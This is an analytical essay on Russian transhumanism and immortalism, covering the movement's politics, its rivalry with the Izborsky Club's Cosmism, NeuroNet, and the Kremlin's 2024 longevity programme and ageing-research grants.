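Batin, Turchin and others turned against capitalism in 2017 for practical reasons. They said that competition among pharmaceutical companies to produce immortality treatments would become a contest to win grants and launder money, and nobody would get closer to a cure. Batin's new interest in cooperation and Open Longevity's insistence on transparency both follow from this argument.

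Bernstein sees a clear transformation here, but the transhumanists' complaint was still that capitalism would fail to deliver the treatment. She points out that they said much less about what would happen afterwards, including whether there would be inequality and injustice. If a company produced a working drug, a socialist would still ask who could afford it, but someone who objects to capitalism only because it would fail to deliver the treatment would have to drop the objection.

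She also says she sees no similar change in American transhumanism, where most activists are libertarians and a libertarian ran for president as the Transhumanist Party's candidate. But she describes an American minority, the technoprogressives, who are left-wing or democratic and avoid the word "transhumanist" because it has become closely tied to libertarianism. France's transhumanist association uses a similar name, Technoprog. Left-wing transhumanism is therefore not peculiar to Russia, though it may be unusual that the criticism there came from two of the movement's leading figures, one of them a businessman. Bernstein relies on what the two wrote to each other online, which is good evidence of how their thinking changed but doesn't show how many others agreed.

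### The charge of conservatism

Kuchinov raised a harder objection with Bernstein, suggesting that immortalism might preserve an unjust society as well as people's bodies. He had in mind cyberpunk stories in which frozen people wake up in a world of runaway capitalism, where biotechnology has only made inequality worse. Later in the interview, he said that transhumanism everywhere seemed to default to the status quo.

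Bernstein answered that immortalists do not value preservation for its own sake, and that freezing a body is a temporary measure until someone finds a better method. Many immortalists want radical biological and political change. For the Fedorovians, resurrection includes a Christian transfiguration of the person. Transhumanists look forward to the Singularity, a point at which technology transforms human life beyond recognition. Some people in both camps hope to change the laws of time and space. Bernstein admitted that some want only to preserve themselves, but she found the movement as a whole so disrespectful of biological laws that "they all seem like punks to me".

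This is a good answer to the claim that immortalists are timid or nostalgic, and her fieldwork qualifies her to give it. It is less effective against the political charge, which concerns what would happen if they succeeded. People could transform themselves completely, even into rays of light, and still keep their shares. Death regularly removes rulers and owners, and a society without it would need another way to do this, such as limits on terms of office or on inheritance. Neither party's announcement proposed one. Bernstein's remark that transhumanists have no critical idea of stability supports Kuchinov's position here more than her own.

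The Fedorovians have a better defence. They want everyone to return at the same time to something like Christian socialism, so no privileged group of early immortals could hold on to power. "This is not a utopia—this is a project," Gacheva says of the common cause. But the project has no timetable, and the inequality that worries Kuchinov would begin much sooner, with the first expensive treatment that worked.

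## Life extension as a national project

Mikhail Batin was asking the state to fight ageing years before he tried to found a party. In his book *Лекарства от старости* ("Medicines for Old Age"), which dates from 2007 or soon after, he wrote that life extension "must become the new national idea". Russian readers knew the phrase from the long discussion, in government and the press, of what could replace communism as the country's official purpose after 1991. According to The Nation, the leading proposals have drawn on the past, most of all on victory in the Second World War. Other Russians wanted a goal for the future, as the Soviets had, and suggested reviving the space programme or creating a better kind of human being.

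A state official connected this search with immortality about a decade before the Russian Transhumanist Movement was founded. In 1994 Vladimir Rubanov, deputy secretary of the Security Council and a former head of the KGB's analytical department, proposed Cosmism as the basis of Russia's national identity, as Juliette Faure recounts in *Russian cosmism a national mythology against transhumanism* (The Conversation, 2021).

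### The demographic argument

Nikolai Zhuravlev, chairman of a bank that supported the publication of Batin's book, made a demographic case for life-extension research in the book's foreword. He wrote that Russian men lived to 58 on average and women to 72, and that Russians died about 15 years earlier than other Europeans. He also cited a United Nations forecast that the population could shrink by a fifth by 2020. The government had started a national health project in 2006, and the ruling party, United Russia, had drawn up programmes such as "Healthy Heart". Zhuravlev wanted the country to add life-extension research to these efforts.

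Batin wanted a national programme to study the mechanisms of ageing, and he thought state bodies should be judged mainly by citizens' life expectancy. He also told readers to vote for candidates who were doing something to lengthen Russian lives. This was closer to a political programme than anything in the Longevity Party's 2012 announcement, because voters could have judged every ministry by the same measure.

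The question on the book's cover is whether a person can live to 200, but the foreword describes men who die at 58, before they are old. The figures support preventing heart disease and discouraging drinking and smoking, which would help those men much sooner than research on ageing would. Batin knew this and supported campaigns against alcohol and tobacco advertising. He estimated that preventing heart disease and cancer would add eight to ten years to average life expectancy. Male life expectancy has since risen to about 68, according to official statistics in a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima carried in 2026, and Russia gained those ten years without a drug that slows ageing.

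Bernstein rejects demography as an explanation of why Russians become immortalists, but immortalists can still use it as an argument when talking to officials. Her chapter on ageing research is titled "Ending Death by Disease", a goal a health ministry could share. Public Books notes another motive running through the projects in her book, a wish for something specifically Russian that would restore the prestige of Sputnik. Valerija Pride expressed a version of it when KrioRus had just frozen four people in one month, telling Bernstein that society was ready for cryonics, "maybe because we're used to grand projects".

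### The Foresight Fleet and NeuroNet

The state funded the Foresight Fleet, three boats whose passengers were supposed to find a technological idea that could succeed the space programme. NeuroNet, one of the groups involved, also received money from Russia's Presidential Council, according to The Nation.

Pavel Luksha, a professor at the Skolkovo management school in Moscow, and the entrepreneur Timur Shchukin founded NeuroNet after working with Dmitry Itskov. They want to link human brains directly through neural interfaces. Shchukin expects people would then solve problems together, because they could no longer misunderstand each other. Luksha predicts communities whose members feel "as one body", with no border between selves. He took inspiration from Tsiolkovsky, who hoped that humans would eventually turn into radiation and merge.

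Neither founder is formally an immortalist. Bernstein told Kuchinov that this may be why she included them, since they care about the survival of humanity as a whole rather than of each person. The transhumanists rejected the idea of a merged mind. In the clearest case of state funding in Bernstein's study, the money therefore went to people who were not trying to abolish death. This suggests that officials were interested in human enhancement and national prestige, but it offers little evidence about their interest in immortality.

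NeuroNet's founders admit that their plan is dangerous. If nobody could hide a thought, a tactless one could start a quarrel or even a war. Children might never learn to read or speak, hackers could steal the contents of a brain, and companies or governments could control minds. Bernstein finds mind control especially alarming because the state sponsoring the project has jailed people for Facebook posts. Luksha told her that humanity would either break through or become extinct, so it had little to lose. That is an argument for taking almost any risk, but someone could agree with him that humanity must learn to think together and still not want the Russian government to run the network.

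### Medvedev's access to power

Danila Medvedev's admirers say he has considerable influence. The Lifeboat Foundation credits him with creating a new faculty at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, known as NBIK, for nano-, bio-, information and cognitive technologies. It also says that he and several other transhumanists spoke in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, in March 2007. It adds that, thanks to him, "even Patriarch Kirill now understands what transhumanism is".

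Medvedev seemed much less powerful when Realnoe Vremya asked him why nobody in government listened to futurologists, and he accepted the premise. He said officials have performance targets to meet and a flood of emails to answer, while futurology needs someone who can stop and think for at least a week. He added that nobody had trained them to plan 30 years ahead. He thought that proper work with futurologists could have kept the number of Covid-19 victims to tens or hundreds.

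Both accounts could be true, because transhumanists could get a hearing without influencing policy. The Liberal Democratic Party, a nationalist party outside government, issued the invitation to the Duma, and Lifeboat Foundation names no law or budget that resulted. A new faculty would be a more solid achievement, but the biography does not explain Medvedev's part in creating it. Batin directed a centre for innovative technologies at the same institute and sat on the board of the Gerontological Society of the Russian Academy of Sciences. So leading transhumanists did hold positions in respectable scientific institutions, but neither man seems to have had a role in deciding what the state funded.

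### Cosmism as a Russian alternative

The transhumanists also had an ideological problem, because influential conservatives embraced their Russian predecessors, the Cosmists, but rejected the transhumanists themselves. Faure describes the Izborsky Club, a think tank founded in 2012 with about 50 members, including academics, politicians, clerics and former soldiers. The presidential administration has paid for part of its work. The club wants to write an ideology for the Russian state, and many of its members want Cosmism to be part of it.

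The club presents Cosmism as Russia's answer to transhumanism, which it considers Western. In November 2020 it devoted an issue of its journal to the contrast. In the club's account, transhumanism frees the individual from human nature by joining people to machines, while Cosmism makes humanity more spiritual and takes the biblical promise of resurrection literally. The club applies the word "transhumanism" to Elon Musk but also to feminism, globalisation and sustainable development. It does not object to technology. Its members call their position "technocratic traditionalism", meaning modern science combined with religious conservatism, and they admire how Stalin modernised the country. Their president, the writer Alexander Prokhanov, speaks of "Cosmism-Leninism".

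The Russian transhumanists seemed to have a fair claim to the same heritage. Medvedev says he is following Fedorov's plan, and Batin's book cites the Russian philosophers who wanted immortality to unite humankind. Both also wanted collective action against death. But leading transhumanists are atheists, and they began by translating the texts of an international movement. Krasnikov points out that the best-known transhumanist works and programmes don't mention Cosmism as a source, which makes it easier to treat the two as rivals. *Russian cosmism and transhumanism*, an article in a Russian academic journal, treats them as rivals without the club's imperial politics, presenting the Cosmists' legacy as an alternative to replacing the human body part by part until it becomes a cyborg.

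The club reads Fedorov selectively. He expected the common cause to end all wars, whereas the club has an imperialist programme and, since 2014, a strategic bomber named in its honour. But Fedorov also had a reactionary side, so the conservatives' reading of him has some basis.

Church attitudes add to the difficulty. The Orthodox clergy disapprove of cryonics, and a patriarch may understand transhumanism without approving of it. Anastasia Gacheva, a believer who works with atheists, complained to Bernstein that a divide was forming between science and religion in Russia.

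The club's influence on the government is harder to judge. Prokhanov showed a film about his national mythology in the Duma in 2019. That year Valery Zorkin, president of the Constitutional Court, quoted a Cosmist philosopher and proposed reading the constitution's words about the people's common destiny as a reference to "universal salvation". Faure takes such episodes as signs that Cosmism is spreading at the highest levels of power. They show that officials can use Cosmist language in public without embarrassment, but none of them included funding for a laboratory.

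### The state programme

In February 2024 Vladimir Putin announced a national project called New Health Preservation Technologies, intended to save 175,000 lives by 2030. RFE/RL (2024) reported that Tatyana Golikova, the deputy prime minister in charge of presenting it, justified it by citing Russia's "demographic trends". She mentioned technologies to slow cell ageing and other ways of increasing lifespans.

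The programme then moved unusually fast. Meduza's *Who wants to live forever?* (2024), an investigation with RFE/RL's Systema unit, describes a letter in which the Health Ministry asked research institutes that June for proposals on four subjects: conditions of old age such as muscle wasting and osteoporosis, the decline of memory and the senses, the ageing immune system, and bioprinting (printing living tissue). One doctor said the letter felt as if it had arrived that day with a deadline of the day before, whereas national projects normally follow meetings and some public discussion.

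Most people outside Russia heard of Putin's interest on 3 September 2025, when a microphone picked up his conversation with Xi Jinping before a military parade in Beijing. According to The Moscow Times' *Putin and Xi Caught on Hot Mic Discussing Longevity and ‘Immortality’* (2025), Putin said through an interpreter that doctors could keep transplanting organs, so people would grow younger and "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that people might live to 150 this century. Asked about it later, Putin spoke only of a significant rise in life expectancy and the social and economic consequences of an older population.

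State grants for ageing research had already grown by then. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Stopping the clock* (2025) counts the ageing projects supported by the Russian Science Foundation, the main state funder of basic research. The Moscow Times gives the totals in its report on the count.

| | 2016–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing projects funded | 7 | 43 |
| Minimum funding, in roubles | 21 million | 172 million |

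Despite this growth, the sums are small. The five-year total of 172 million roubles is less than 0.5 per cent of the foundation's 2025 budget. The foundation awarded 34 of the grants between 2021 and 2023, before Putin announced the national project, so the project can't explain most of the rise. One of the 2025 grants went to Maria Vorontsova, an endocrinologist and Putin's eldest daughter. It could be worth up to 30 million roubles, more than the minimum total for all ageing projects in 2016–2020.

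The national project is much larger. To Vima puts it at $26 billion, but that covers all of New Health Preservation Technologies, and fighting ageing is only one of its priorities. In 2024 a source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that no national project could cover the cost of developing the new medicines. By April 2026 the government was announcing work on a gene therapy to slow cell ageing, and its scientists hoped to replace human organs by 2030 with printed ones or with organs grown in miniature pigs. So far they report printing human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland. Alexander Ostrovsky, who founded Russia's leading bioprinting laboratory and left the country after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, thinks that without publications their statements are closer to dreams than results.

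In November 2026 the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre that now also works on genetics, and a Moscow surgical centre set up a bank of blood samples from long-lived primates. Meduza's *Vladimir Putin has talked about living to 150* (2026) reports that the institute keeps more than 7,000 monkeys of 22 species, and that scientists are examining the blood vessels, brains and other organs of animals aged 18 to over 30. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the institute's head, said the research would prepare the way for a system to extend human lifespan.

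### Healthy old age or no death

Most of this work aims at a healthier old age. Preserving people's muscles and memory for longer may not lengthen their lives. In an interview with HSE University, one Russian ageing laboratory said it "does not aim to directly prolong human life". Kovalchuk has said that immortality is difficult to discuss but that the ability to repair people will grow. Organ replacement is harder to classify, because a single new kidney is ordinary medicine but Putin was describing transplants repeated indefinitely.

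Vorontsova made the distinction most clearly in October 2026, when she divided the task into two stages, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin’s Daughter Says Fear of Death Will Drive Advances Against Aging* (2026). In the first, people would reach what she considers their natural span of 85 to 90 years through good habits, proper food and regular check-ups. In the second, they would "cheat God or nature" by living longer, though she admitted that science had made limited progress there. Russian men live to about 68 on average, 17 to 22 years short of the first stage's goal.

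She also complained that drugs against ageing are hard to test, because a trial needs a clear diagnosis and ageing does not count as a disease. If regulators accepted the transhumanists' claim that everyone is terminally ill with ageing, that obstacle would be removed. She expected the "universal human fear of death" to push medicine into tackling ageing within 10 to 20 years, a prediction that any of the speakers at the 2012 rally could have made.

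### Where the programme came from

Such echoes are easy to find. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, an essay about Fedorov, opens with Putin and Xi. Batin's book included gene therapy and the engineering of new organs among the ways to extend life, and Medvedev has campaigned for artificial organs. But scientists all over the world work on these technologies, so a transhumanist and a minister could both have learned about printed organs from the same news. Meduza traces Russian bioprinting to an idea that became popular internationally in the mid-2000s, and to a private medical company that opened a laboratory to pursue it.

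The direct evidence points to Kovalchuk. A source close to the Kremlin told Meduza that he was obsessed with immortality and had brought the idea to the president, and two other sources named him as the likely lobbyist. All three sources are anonymous, but Kovalchuk is a close friend of Putin, his brother is one of Putin's main allies, and he oversees the genetics programme that employs Vorontsova. His views on remaking human beings resemble those of the Izborsky Club more than the transhumanists'. In 2015 he warned that the West was moving towards breeding "servant humans" with little self-awareness.

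The age of Russia's leaders is the other likely explanation. Putin was 71 when he announced the project, and most of his closest aides are in their seventies. A Moscow hospital specialist called it "the whims of an aging Politburo", and Mark Galeotti, writing in The Spectator, thought it hardly surprising that an ageing autocrat would pay for such research. Vladimir Khavinson, a gerontologist whom Putin decorated, said openly that he wanted to prolong the life of a leader whose departure would throw Russia into crisis. The interest predates Putin, as Stalin praised a physician, Oleksandr Bogomolets, who claimed that people could live to 150.

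None of the reporting credits the Russian Transhumanist Movement or Batin's foundation with any part in this. The subjects in the ministry's letter do not include cryonics, which is the Movement's own scientific priority and would have been the clearest sign of its influence. Twenty years of campaigning may still have made officials less embarrassed to talk about defeating ageing. This is hard to rule out, but nobody has shown it.

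Batin wants no credit for the project. He moved to the United States after the invasion of 2022, because "we want to prolong life" and "war is about shortening it". He told Meduza that the state could allocate the money but had nobody to create the technology, since Russian research on ageing was extremely poor. His own book judged state bodies by how long citizens lived, and by that test the government was failing badly. The project was meant to save 175,000 lives, and when Meduza published its investigation, it estimated that more than 120,000 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine.

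Bernstein does not appear to have commented on the programme. Her CV of April 2026 lists no work on it, and her next book, due in 2027, is about the Arctic ecosystem project. Her last listed lectures in Russia, including one at the Fedorov Museum-Library, were in 2021. Her worry about NeuroNet also applies in one respect to the new programme, because the state would again own the technology. Officials who control a scarce treatment could decide who receives it, and Khavinson had already named his first patient.
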